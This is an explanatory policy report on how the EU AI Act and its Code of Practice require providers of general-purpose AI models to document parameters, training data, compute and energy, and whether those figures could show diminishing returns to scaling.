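# Scaling data in the EU's documentation duties for general-purpose AI models

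## What the EU rules require and what returns to scale means

The Artificial Intelligence Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and sets separate duties for the makers of general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many distinct tasks and be built into other companies' products. The model's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers must keep technical documentation that includes how many parameters a model has (the numbers it learns in training), how much data and computation went into training it, and how much energy that took.

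The same quantities are central to a dispute about AI progress. Developers have improved their models largely by scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computation. Some observers argue that the improvement from scaling is shrinking. Outsiders find that hard to check because the leading developers publish few of the figures. The figures that EU law already makes companies record might be enough to settle whether scaling is still worthwhile. That depends on how precisely companies have to record them, and on what result would count as scaling no longer being worthwhile.

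### From Article 53 to the Form

Under Article 53(1)(a) of the Act (consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page), a provider must draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must cover the model's training process, testing process and evaluation results. Some open-source models are exempt. The provider keeps the documentation until the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, asks for it.

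Section 1 of the European Union's *Annex XI* lists the minimum documentation required of all providers. Along with descriptions of the model's tasks, licence and design, it includes the number of parameters, the number of data points, the computational resources for training, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. It doesn't specify how precise these figures must be, so a provider that wrote "roughly 10^25 operations" and one that wrote "2.43 × 10^25" would both appear to have supplied the item. It barely specifies units either. Floating point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps in which engineers count computation, appear only as an example of how a provider might express computational resources, and a "data point" could be a fragment of a word or a whole document. Providers also have to supply the listed information only "as appropriate to the size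 and risk profile of the model".

Section 2 of Annex XI adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Providers of these models must also describe how they evaluated the model and what the results were, how they tested it against deliberate attack, how they adapted it, and how its software components fit together. These duties add no further measure of scale, but the evaluation results are relevant to returns to scale because they record how the model performed at its scale.

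A separate list covers downstream providers, the companies that build a general-purpose model into their own AI systems, and gives them much less information. According to the European Commission's *Annex XII* page, they are entitled to the model's architecture and number of parameters, the types of input and output, and the type, provenance and curation of the training data. The list has no entry for compute, energy or the number of data points, so the annex gives a firm that builds a medical assistant on another company's model no right to those figures.

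The units and the precision come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Article 53(4) lets providers rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard appears. Providers that follow neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories to the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must demonstrate compliance on transparency in another way, and the Act does not oblige it to match the Code's precision.

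*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, by Oliver and Bommasani, commits signatories to documenting at least the information listed in the Model Documentation Form by the time they place a model on the market. They don't have to use the Form itself to record it. Signatories must also update the record when the model changes and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model's release on the market. This should preserve a dated series of figures for each provider, which would be useful for studying trends. Oliver and Bommasani add that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

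The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* covers far more than scale, including acceptable-use policies and measures against biased data. The table lists its six scaling fields and the precision each recipient can expect. National authorities, the bodies each member state designates to supervise the Act, receive information on request through the AI Office. Downstream providers receive theirs without having to ask.

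| Field | Unit | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Parameters | At least two significant figures | One of eight ranges, from 1–500 million to over 1 trillion | The same range |
| Data points (training, testing and validation separately) | A unit the provider defines, such as tokens, documents, images or hours of video | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |
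| Training time | Wall-clock days and hardware-days (chips multiplied by days, by chip type) | At least one significant figure | One of four ranges: under 1 month, 1–3, 3–6, over 6 months | Nothing |
| Training compute | FLOP | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training energy | Megawatt-hours | At least two significant figures, or "N/A" if a compute or hardware supplier withholds critical information | The same | Nothing |
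| Inference compute (running the finished model) | FLOP for a benchmark task the provider describes | At least two significant figures | The same | Nothing |

The figures recorded for the AI Office are fairly exact. Most are rounded to two significant figures, which changes a number by at most about 5 per cent. For example, a recorded 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP means a value between 2.35 and 2.45 × 10^25. Training time is rounded to one significant figure, so it is less exact.

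National authorities receive much less detail. A count anywhere from 2.5 × 10^13 to 3.5 × 10^13 tokens (the units of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads) can be reported to them as 3 × 10^13. They receive compute only as an order of magnitude, which covers a tenfold range, and the Form has no rule on whether 7 × 10^24 should be recorded as 10^24 or 10^25, an ambiguity close to the threshold for systemic risk. Oddly, they receive the energy figure to two significant figures, just as the AI Office does. An authority that knew which chips the provider had used could probably use the energy figure to estimate the compute more precisely.

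Downstream providers get only the parameter range. Annex XII entitles them to the "number of parameters", but the Form gives this as a range, and the upper limit of the 100 to 500 billion range is five times the lower limit.

The compute and energy fields accept measured or estimated values, and an estimate given to two significant figures can still be far from the true value. Whether two providers' numbers are comparable depends on what each counted, which separate Commission guidelines address for compute. Article 53(5) lets the Commission set measurement and calculation methods for compute, training time and energy by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, so that the documentation becomes "comparable and verifiable". Without such an act, each provider describes its own method next to its compute and energy figures. Article 53(6) lets the Commission amend Annexes XI and XII as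 the technology changes, so it could add a quantity to them without a new law.

### The dates and the 2026 amendments

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models, in the first year the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith and help them comply fully. Enforcement, including fines, was due to start a year later, and the Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the AI Office began enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026.

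Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This delay complicates the study of returns to scale. Researchers need figures for older models to judge whether the newest ones gain less from scale than their predecessors did, and the documentation for many of those older models may not be complete until the second half of 2027.

A July 2026 regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, 2026) postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems and amended dozens of other provisions, but it did not change the text of Article 53, Annex XI or Annex XII. The "Article 53" that the Omnibus amends is in the EU's civil aviation regulation. The Omnibus also keeps the Commission's power to set measurement methods, which runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

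One amendment to the Act removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by implementing act, which would have given the code formal legal effect across the Union. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission instead assesses whether a code covers the Act's obligations and publishes its conclusion on whether the code is adequate. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have already judged the present Code adequate. The Form's standard of two significant figures therefore remains voluntary, though providers have a strong practical incentive to follow it.

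### What a scaling law predicts

To say whether scaling still pays, one first needs a measure of what it buys. Researchers most often use the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average, over a large body of text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came:

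L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t, given the tokens before it), for a text of T tokens.

A lower loss is better. A model with a loss of 2.0 gives the right token a probability of about 13.5 per cent on average (the geometric mean), as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely options. This number is the perplexity, e^L, which expresses the loss L on another scale.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of data. A common form is

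L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, a and b are positive constants that researchers estimate from the runs. E is the floor. Text is partly unpredictable, and even an ideal model could not know every next word. The term A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from having a model of finite size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having finite data. These two terms together make up the reducible loss, the part that more parameters and more data can remove.

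Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known estimates in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. These values are specific to their data and methods, so they serve here only to show how such a law behaves.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size of Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla, the formula predicts a loss of about 1.94. This is the sum of the floor of 1.69, 0.08 for the limited model size and 0.16 for the limited data. Multiplying both parameters and tokens by ten takes about a hundred times as much compute, because training compute grows roughly with their product. It lowers the predicted loss by 0.123, to 1.81. A second hundredfold increase in compute lowers it by 0.061, to 1.75, and a third by only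 0.031, so each increase yields about half the improvement of the one before.

Returns diminish from the first training run for any positive exponents, whatever the other constants. Multiplying N by k multiplies the term A/N^a by k^(−a). With a = 0.34, doubling the parameters always removes about 21 per cent of that term, whatever the model's size. Each doubling removes the same percentage of a smaller remainder, so the absolute gain keeps falling. The gain per added parameter falls even faster. The slope of the term is −aA/N^(a+1), so an extra billion parameters reduces the term by about 22 times less for a model ten times as large. The data term behaves in the same way.

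### Diminishing returns and a wall

Scaling laws therefore predict shrinking gains. If a developer multiplies its compute by a hundred and gains 0.061, after gaining 0.123 from the previous hundredfold increase, the law has held exactly. For this dispute, a wall means returns below what the earlier law predicts. If the developer had gained only 0.02, the law would have stopped holding.

On ordinary axes, every scaling-law curve drops steeply and then flattens, so it looks like a plateau even when loss is still falling as predicted. Researchers usually plot the logarithm of the reducible loss against the logarithm of the compute. If a developer raises parameters and data in the right proportion, the law appears as a straight line on this plot. If scaling hit a wall, the points would drift above that line.

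Even a real plateau can be consistent with the scaling law. If a developer keeps the data fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens and only enlarges the model, the constants above imply that the loss can fall by at most 0.08, however many parameters the developer adds, because the data term stays the same. An observer who knew only the compute would see it rise while improvement stopped, and might well conclude that scaling no longer worked, when the developer needed more data.

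Compute alone can mislead in the other direction too. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, using about the same compute as Chinchilla. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. The difference of nearly 0.06 comes purely from how DeepMind divided its compute between parameters and data, and it is almost as large as the gain from the second hundredfold increase in the example. A developer that switched from Gopher's split to Chinchilla's would seem to have found new returns to scale. So the separate fields for parameters and data points matter at least as much as the compute figure that the Act uses for its threshold.

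The floor, E, is also uncertain because it can only be estimated, not observed directly. When Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated the constants from the DeepMind results in 2024, they put E at about 1.82 instead of 1.69, a difference larger than the whole gain from the first hundredfold increase. If the true floor is higher than forecasters assumed, the largest models will fall short of the forecast. That would count as a wall under the definition above, even though the cause would be a misjudged floor rather than a change in how training works. A small improvement in loss also need not mean a small improvement in usefulness. The formula does not show how much better a model with a loss of 1.75 writes software than a model with a loss of 1.81, or what a customer would pay for the difference.

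A test for a wall thus needs a scaling law fitted to earlier models, along with the parameter count (N), the amount of training data (D) and the loss (L) of a new one. Rounding would hardly affect the test at the AI Office, since errors of 5 per cent in both N and D change the predicted loss by less than 0.004 for a model of Chinchilla's size. A national authority working from the compute figure would have a much less precise prediction, because a tenfold uncertainty in well-allocated compute corresponds to about 30 per cent of the reducible loss, or 0.07 for the same model. The larger obstacle for both is that the Form has fields for N, D and compute but none for L.

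## Training compute: what providers must count

Providers report a single training-compute figure on the Form, but they use computation in many ways before releasing a model. A provider may use one model to generate artificial training text, train another on that text, abandon several experimental runs and use a third model to grade the results. The fullest official guidance on which of these operations to count is in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

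### Two definitions

For an ordinary general-purpose model, the annex defines training compute as the total compute that directly contributes to updates of the model's parameters. For a systemic-risk model, it is the cumulative compute used to train the model. Providers also use the cumulative figure to work out whether a model is over the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

The cumulative definition is broader. It comes from recital 111 in the Act's preamble, which covers the activities and methods that developers use to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. The recital's examples are pretraining (the long first phase, when a language model learns to predict text), fine-tuning (shorter training afterwards for particular tasks or behaviour) and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a model). As a general rule, which the annex applies, the European Commission wants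 providers to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

| Use of compute | Cumulative figure |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible | Counts, including samples the provider discards |
| Training other weights that the provider merges, averages or starts from | Counts |
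| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count |
| Evaluations, attack testing and other pure diagnosis | Need not count |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments that help only through what people learn from them | Need not count |
| Training the parent ("teacher") model in distillation | Need not count |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | Need not count |
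| Recomputing activations (intermediate results) to save memory | Need not count |

Read literally, "need not" means a provider may still include any of the last six items, so two providers could give different totals for the same training run and both follow the guidelines.

The line between discarded data and a failed experiment is also hard to draw. In the annex's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. If the provider had discarded all 100 because the technique didn't work, it could have left out that compute. A provider that generates ten datasets and trains on one could describe the other nine as either discarded data or failed experiments.

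The annex does not specify how to count training compute when merged models share a base model. Counting the base model's compute once seems right, since counting it again for each merged model would include operations that nobody performed.

Using two definitions can distort comparisons of a developer's models over time. Suppose a developer uses 30 per cent as much compute to generate private synthetic data as it does to update parameters. Its first model takes 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP for updates and 2.1 × 10^24 for data generation. The sum is below 10^25, so the ordinary definition applies and the recorded figure is 7.0 × 10^24. The developer then doubles both amounts for its second model. The new total is above the threshold, so the cumulative definition applies and the recorded figure is 1.8 × 10^25. Recorded compute has grown 2.6-fold while actual compute has only doubled, so the second model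 would seem to have gained less from its compute than it did.

### Two ways to estimate it

Providers can work from the hardware or from the model. The hardware-based formula is

C = N × L × H × U,

where C is training compute, N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak number of operations that one chip can perform per second, and U is the share of that peak the chips achieved on average. (N and L have other meanings in a scaling law, where they are the parameters and the loss.) If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

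One of the annex's examples is an unnamed language model with a billion parameters, "Model H", which took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s. That is N and L already multiplied together, and it comes to 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds. The annex takes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and assumes that the chips achieved half of it, so

C = 1.33 × 10^9 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

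The annex gives 6.5 × 10^23, apparently because the Commission truncated the figure instead of rounding it. The assumed utilisation affects the result much more. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts typical utilisation in language-model training at 20 to 60 per cent. At 30 per cent, the same chip hours would give only 4.0 × 10^23. A provider can measure its own utilisation, but an outsider who knows only the chip hours has to guess it.

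The architecture-based method counts the operations that the model's design requires. For large dense language models, which use every parameter on every token, the annex gives the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counted again each time the model rereads them. Erben and colleagues explain the factor of six. Running a token forward through the model to get a prediction takes about two operations per parameter. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about four. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, need the active parameters in place of the total.

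For the annex's "Model A", with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, the result is

C ≈ 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

"Model C" has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A model more than six times its size used less compute and stayed below 10^23 FLOP. The Commission treats training compute above that threshold, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as an indication that a model is general-purpose.

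The approximation leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in a long text, but this omission is usually small. In Erben and colleagues' comparison for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, about 6 per cent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

The two methods agree less well with each other. The study found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to try both, and it cites earlier work that put the maximum at about two. Recomputed activations may explain part of this difference. Activations are intermediate results from the forward pass that a chip needs during the backward pass, and developers short of memory often discard them and calculate them again. Recomputing all of them adds another forward pass, which raises the operations per parameter and token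 from six to about eight. Chip logs can include this extra third, which 6 × P × D always leaves out.

### The 30 per cent margin

Providers may use any method as long as the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. The European Commission also expects them to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

This margin is much wider than the error from rounding an entry on the Form to two significant figures. If a provider records 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the true value could be from 1.7 × 10^25 to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

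Comparisons between models are even less reliable, because both figures can be wrong. If one model's recorded compute is twice another's, the true ratio could in extreme cases be as low as 1.08 or as high as 3.7, which would badly distort a slope fitted through a few models. A provider that estimates both models in the same way will probably make similar errors in both, and these largely cancel out. There is no reason to expect errors by different providers to cancel.

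The margin is also wide enough that any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could reflect a true value on either side of the 10^25 threshold.

Providers may not need this much room when they fill in the Form. The Commission allows the margin because precise estimates can be difficult, for example before training is complete. Providers sometimes have to estimate that early because they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. By the time they place the model on the market, they have the chip logs and token counts. Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to keep careful accounts of something so expensive. Still, the two methods' estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is about as large as the margin. A provider that reported the lower estimate would exceed the 30 per cent limit if the higher one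 was right, while one that reported the higher estimate would be just within the limit if the lower one was right.

### Hard cases

Training compute figures are useful for studying returns to scale only if similar training produces similar figures. Four cases test whether it does.

**Published synthetic data.** Providers may leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data if they publish the data. Suppose two companies train identical models, each using 8 × 10^24 FLOP to update the parameters and 3 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data, but only one publishes its data. The company that keeps its data private must count 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes that its model has systemic risk. The company that publishes may count only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. On a chart of capability against compute, its model would appear to have reached the same capability with 27 per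 cent less.

The Commission made the exemption because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. That makes sense for a company that downloads the data, but the company that generated it knows it is synthetic. The annex doesn't distinguish between the two companies or set a date by which the data must be public.

Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute. A model with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token. If the developer keeps only one sample in ten, a trillion usable tokens take about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is close to the systemic-risk threshold before any training on them has begun. A developer that buys private synthetic data from another company should apparently also count the compute used to generate it, because the rule depends on whether the data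 is public, not on who produced it. The buyer may not know how large the other company's model was.

Erben and colleagues would exclude the generation of reusable synthetic data, whether the data is public or private. They compare it to preparing a dataset, since the same data can train many different models. Excluding it would give the two identical models the same compute figure. But the exclusion is hard to reconcile with recital 111, which names synthetic data generation as something to count, and the study acknowledges this conflict.

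**Distillation.** In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger teacher. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the developer also trained the teacher, with 400 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens, that took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, fifty times as much. The annex lets the provider leave all of the teacher's training out of the student's figure. If the student does nearly as well as its teacher, a chart of these figures would show a very large gain in efficiency, even though the student depended on the teacher's training run. The Form might still reveal the connection, because the provider has to describe any models it used to generate synthetic data.

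Running the teacher also takes compute. In one common form of distillation, the teacher processes every training token and outputs probabilities for the next one, and the student learns to match them. For this student and teacher, that takes 2 × 400 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 17 times as much as training the student. The annex excludes only the compute used to train the teacher. Under its general rule, the teacher's forward passes should probably count because they contributed to the student's capabilities, and Erben and colleagues would count them too. An 8-billion-parameter model would then be over the systemic-risk threshold almost entirely because of the compute used to run the teacher. A provider that read the exclusion as covering the forward passes too would record 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, the compute used to train the student.

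Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm commentary, gives another reading of the guidelines, in which the compute of a distilled or quantised model includes that of the original model. This is plausible for quantisation, which stores a finished model's weights in fewer bits, because the annex requires providers to count the training of any weights they reuse. For distillation, it contradicts the annex's list. A student that starts from some of its teacher's weights and is then distilled falls under both rules, and the annex doesn't specify which prevails.

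In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The compute used for these adjustments clearly counts under both definitions. Providers need not count the compute used to train a scoring model. The annex doesn't mention the compute used to generate the attempts, which can exceed that used for the adjustments.

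For a systemic-risk model, the better reading is that the attempts count toward training compute, because they are private data that a model generated for training. The rule on discarded samples would then cover the attempts the developer doesn't use. The ordinary definition is less clear, because generating an attempt does not itself update any parameters but is necessary for the update.

If a model with 100 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts and its provider trains on a quarter of them, generating the attempts takes 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP and the training updates take 1.5 × 10^24. The provider could record 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the updates alone or 3.5 × 10^24 for both, depending on how it interprets "directly".

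Erben and colleagues propose settling this by counting any computation that updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs specific to the model in its current state. The attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning would count because they create such inputs. Their main example is AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only about 10^11 to train on the result, so counting only the updates would capture around 0.2 per cent of the total. The imbalance is usually smaller in language models, but it is no longer a marginal issue for them. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of its R1 model's compute after pretraining, most notably to improve its reasoning. They roughly estimate that supervised fine-tuning took 1 per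 cent of the compute for an earlier model, Llama 3.1 405B.

**Low-precision arithmetic.** Chips can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving roughly doubles the number of operations they can perform per second. The annex counts every operation equally, regardless of precision. A developer that performs 2.0 × 10^25 operations with 8-bit numbers records the same figure as one that performs them with 16-bit numbers on the same chips, even though the first finishes in about half the time.

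This rule works well for studying how computation affects a model's performance. Erben and colleagues report that models trained with the same number of operations differ only marginally in performance between 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. The rule is less suited to studying the effect of spending, since a developer that switches to lower precision gets more operations for the same budget. Providers also have to be careful with the hardware formula, because entering a chip's 16-bit peak for an 8-bit run, with a utilisation figure measured against the 8-bit peak, would give about half the true amount.

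Counting all operations equally becomes contentious for experimental models such as BitNet, which replace most multiplications with much simpler operations. For such models, the study suggests cutting the factor of six to about 0.16, based on the energy the operations consume. That would make the recorded compute nearly 40 times smaller, but it is hard to reconcile with the study's own advice to count all operations equally regardless of precision.

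### Whether the annex governs the Form

The Commission wrote the annex to help companies find out whether they meet the Act's compute thresholds. The annex defines "training compute" as the term is used in the guidelines. The Form is part of the Code of Practice, which the Commission published eight days before the guidelines, and it does not refer to the annex. Its compute field is for the "amount of computation used for training", and the provider chooses the method. So neither document requires providers to follow the annex's rules when they fill in that field.

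Many providers will probably use those rules because they have to make the calculation for the thresholds anyway, and the Commission would probably ask questions if a company notified it of one figure and put another on the Form. But a provider could also answer the Form's question accurately by recording only its pretraining compute and saying so in the description of its method. Anyone who compares entries therefore has to read the descriptions first. Both the AI Office and the national authorities can request them.

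A delegated act under Article 53(5) would remove most of this freedom. It would be binding, unlike the guidelines, and would also apply to providers that have not signed the Code's transparency chapter.

No such act appears to have been adopted by early December 2026, and it may not have been a priority. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises press reporting on an internal Commission note from February, which listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and energy reporting among the items to set aside. The summary doesn't mention Article 53(5), but an act on measuring energy would fall under energy reporting. The Commission has adopted an implementing act on general-purpose models, which entered into force on 10 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing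 Act*, it covers how the Commission evaluates models and conducts proceedings that may lead to fines, not how to measure compute.

The threshold review is separate from the question of a common measurement method, and its outcome was also uncertain. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to and tens of models were about to pass 10^25 FLOP.

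The guidelines also seem to be unchanged. In May 2026, the page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still carried only the version of 18 July 2025. A law firm's update from July, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. But it describes the same 10^23 FLOP criterion, so these dates are more likely to be mistakes than signs of a new text. The Commission has said that it will review the guidelines when experience or technology requires it, and that the list of exclusions may change. If the list changes, earlier and later figures will not be comparable unless providers recalculate the earlier ones.

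### How good a measure compute is

Erben and colleagues, whose study does not represent the Commission's views, conclude that training compute is the best available proxy for a model's capability before deployment. Developers can estimate compute before training, outsiders can check it to some extent without seeing trade secrets, and it tracks the developer's spending. Earlier research on 231 language models found that those with more training compute tended to predict text better.

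The study also finds that the link between compute and capability has weakened. One reason is that techniques applied after pretraining can improve a model a lot with very little compute. In one experiment it cites, a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45 to 68 per cent on a test of school mathematics after fine-tuning that took about 2 per cent of its original training compute. In another example, the research institute AllenAI trained its model Tülu 405B on pairs of better and worse answers. This took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original total, and raised the model's average score from 58.2 to 61.2. On a plot of scores against compute, these gains would appear as almost vertical jumps that have nothing to do with scale. Another reason is that models can improve by doing more computation when they answer a question, which the training figure leaves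 out.

Much of this matters less for the study's purpose, which is to help regulators use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The study recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. When thresholds are a factor of ten apart, mistaking 2 × 10^25 for 4 × 10^25 seldom changes a model's classification. The study would also let providers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total. But an error of that size could make it impossible to tell whether the latest doubling of compute brought a smaller gain than the one before.

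Their proposal for checking the figures would help with both tasks. They recommend that providers report both a hardware-based and a parameter-based estimate and use the geometric mean. Each estimate in a typical pair would be within about 18 per cent of that mean. The Form does not ask for two estimates, but it collects parameters, tokens and chip-days, so the AI Office could roughly calculate both itself, though it would have to ask the provider for the utilisation rate.

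## Parameter count and inference compute

The Form has a field for a model's total number of parameters but none for its active parameters, the ones used to process each token. In many of the largest language models, only a small share of the parameters is active for any one token, so the total is a poor guide to compute. The AI Office can often estimate the number of active parameters from the field for inference compute.

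### What the top range hides

The AI Office could use the figure it receives to tell a model with 1.1 trillion parameters from one with 2.8 trillion. National authorities and downstream providers would learn only that both have more than a trillion, because they receive a range and the highest range has no upper limit.

Several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have already reached that range. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives 2.8 trillion. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) puts Mistral Large 4 at one trillion, right on the boundary, but that figure is rounded and the correct range depends on the exact count. The range hides little about open-weight models, since anyone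 can count their parameters.

The top range hides far more about closed models, whose developers don't publish parameter counts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimated the size of closed models by asking them obscure factual questions, since a model needs parameters to store facts. Several were plausibly larger than the largest open model at the time, which had 1.6 trillion parameters. But the estimates could be off by a factor of about three in either direction, so an estimate of 3 trillion means anything from roughly 1 to 9 trillion. A national authority that learned such a model was in the top range could rule out very little of that span.

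This uncertainty matters for a test of returns to scale. At one trillion parameters, the model-size term in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula is 0.034, and it falls towards zero as the model grows. An authority that knows only that a model is in the top range therefore can't predict its loss to better than 0.034, which is more than the whole gain of 0.031 from the third hundredfold increase in compute in the earlier example.

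### Total and active parameters

Each layer of a typical language model has an attention part, which relates a token to the others in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token passes through both parts in full. In a mixture-of-experts model, the developer replaces the feed-forward part with many smaller networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores.

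The developer can then give the model more room for knowledge by adding experts, without adding much computation per token. More experts take more memory, because the chips have to hold every expert in case the router picks it. The review *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls this design the main way that production systems separate a model's capacity from the cost of running it.

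DeepSeek-V3 is an older model, but its developer published all the figures needed for a worked example. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Of its 61 layers, 58 contain experts. Each of those 58 layers has one shared expert that processes every token and 256 routed experts, of which the router selects eight for each token.

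These details explain the gap between the model's 671 billion total parameters and its 37 billion active ones. Each routed expert consists of three 7,168-by-2,048 matrices, or about 44 million parameters, so the routed experts hold about 654 billion in total. Each token uses one in 32 of these experts, which leaves about 634 billion parameters unused and 37 billion active. Different tokens use different experts, so all of them are trained, but each on an average of only about 460 billion of the 14.8 trillion tokens.

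The formula for training compute gives very different results for the two counts:

6 × 671 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP (total parameters)

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (active parameters)

The higher figure, 6.0 × 10^25 operations, is six times the threshold for systemic risk, and the lower one is a third of it. The lower figure is right, because idle experts perform no operations. DeepSeek's chip records confirm this, showing that pretraining took 2.664 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, or 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds. To reach the higher figure in that time, each chip would have needed to perform about 6,200 trillion operations per second. The H800 is a variant of the H100, whose peak is 989 trillion per second at 16 bits and about twice that at 8 bits. The lower figure requires 340 trillion per second, which is plausible.

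The European Commission's annex on training compute defines P in the formula 6 × P × D as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for "some dense" large models. A provider that overlooked this restriction and applied the formula to DeepSeek-V3 would overstate the model's training compute 18-fold.

The mixture-of-experts design is now common among large open models, and the share of parameters used per token varies a good deal. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters that uses 13 billion per token. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported that each token in Kimi K3 activates 16 of 896 routed experts.

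| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Range on the Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 500 billion–1 trillion |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 400 billion | 13 billion | 3.3% | 100–500 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | 100–500 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% | On the boundary |
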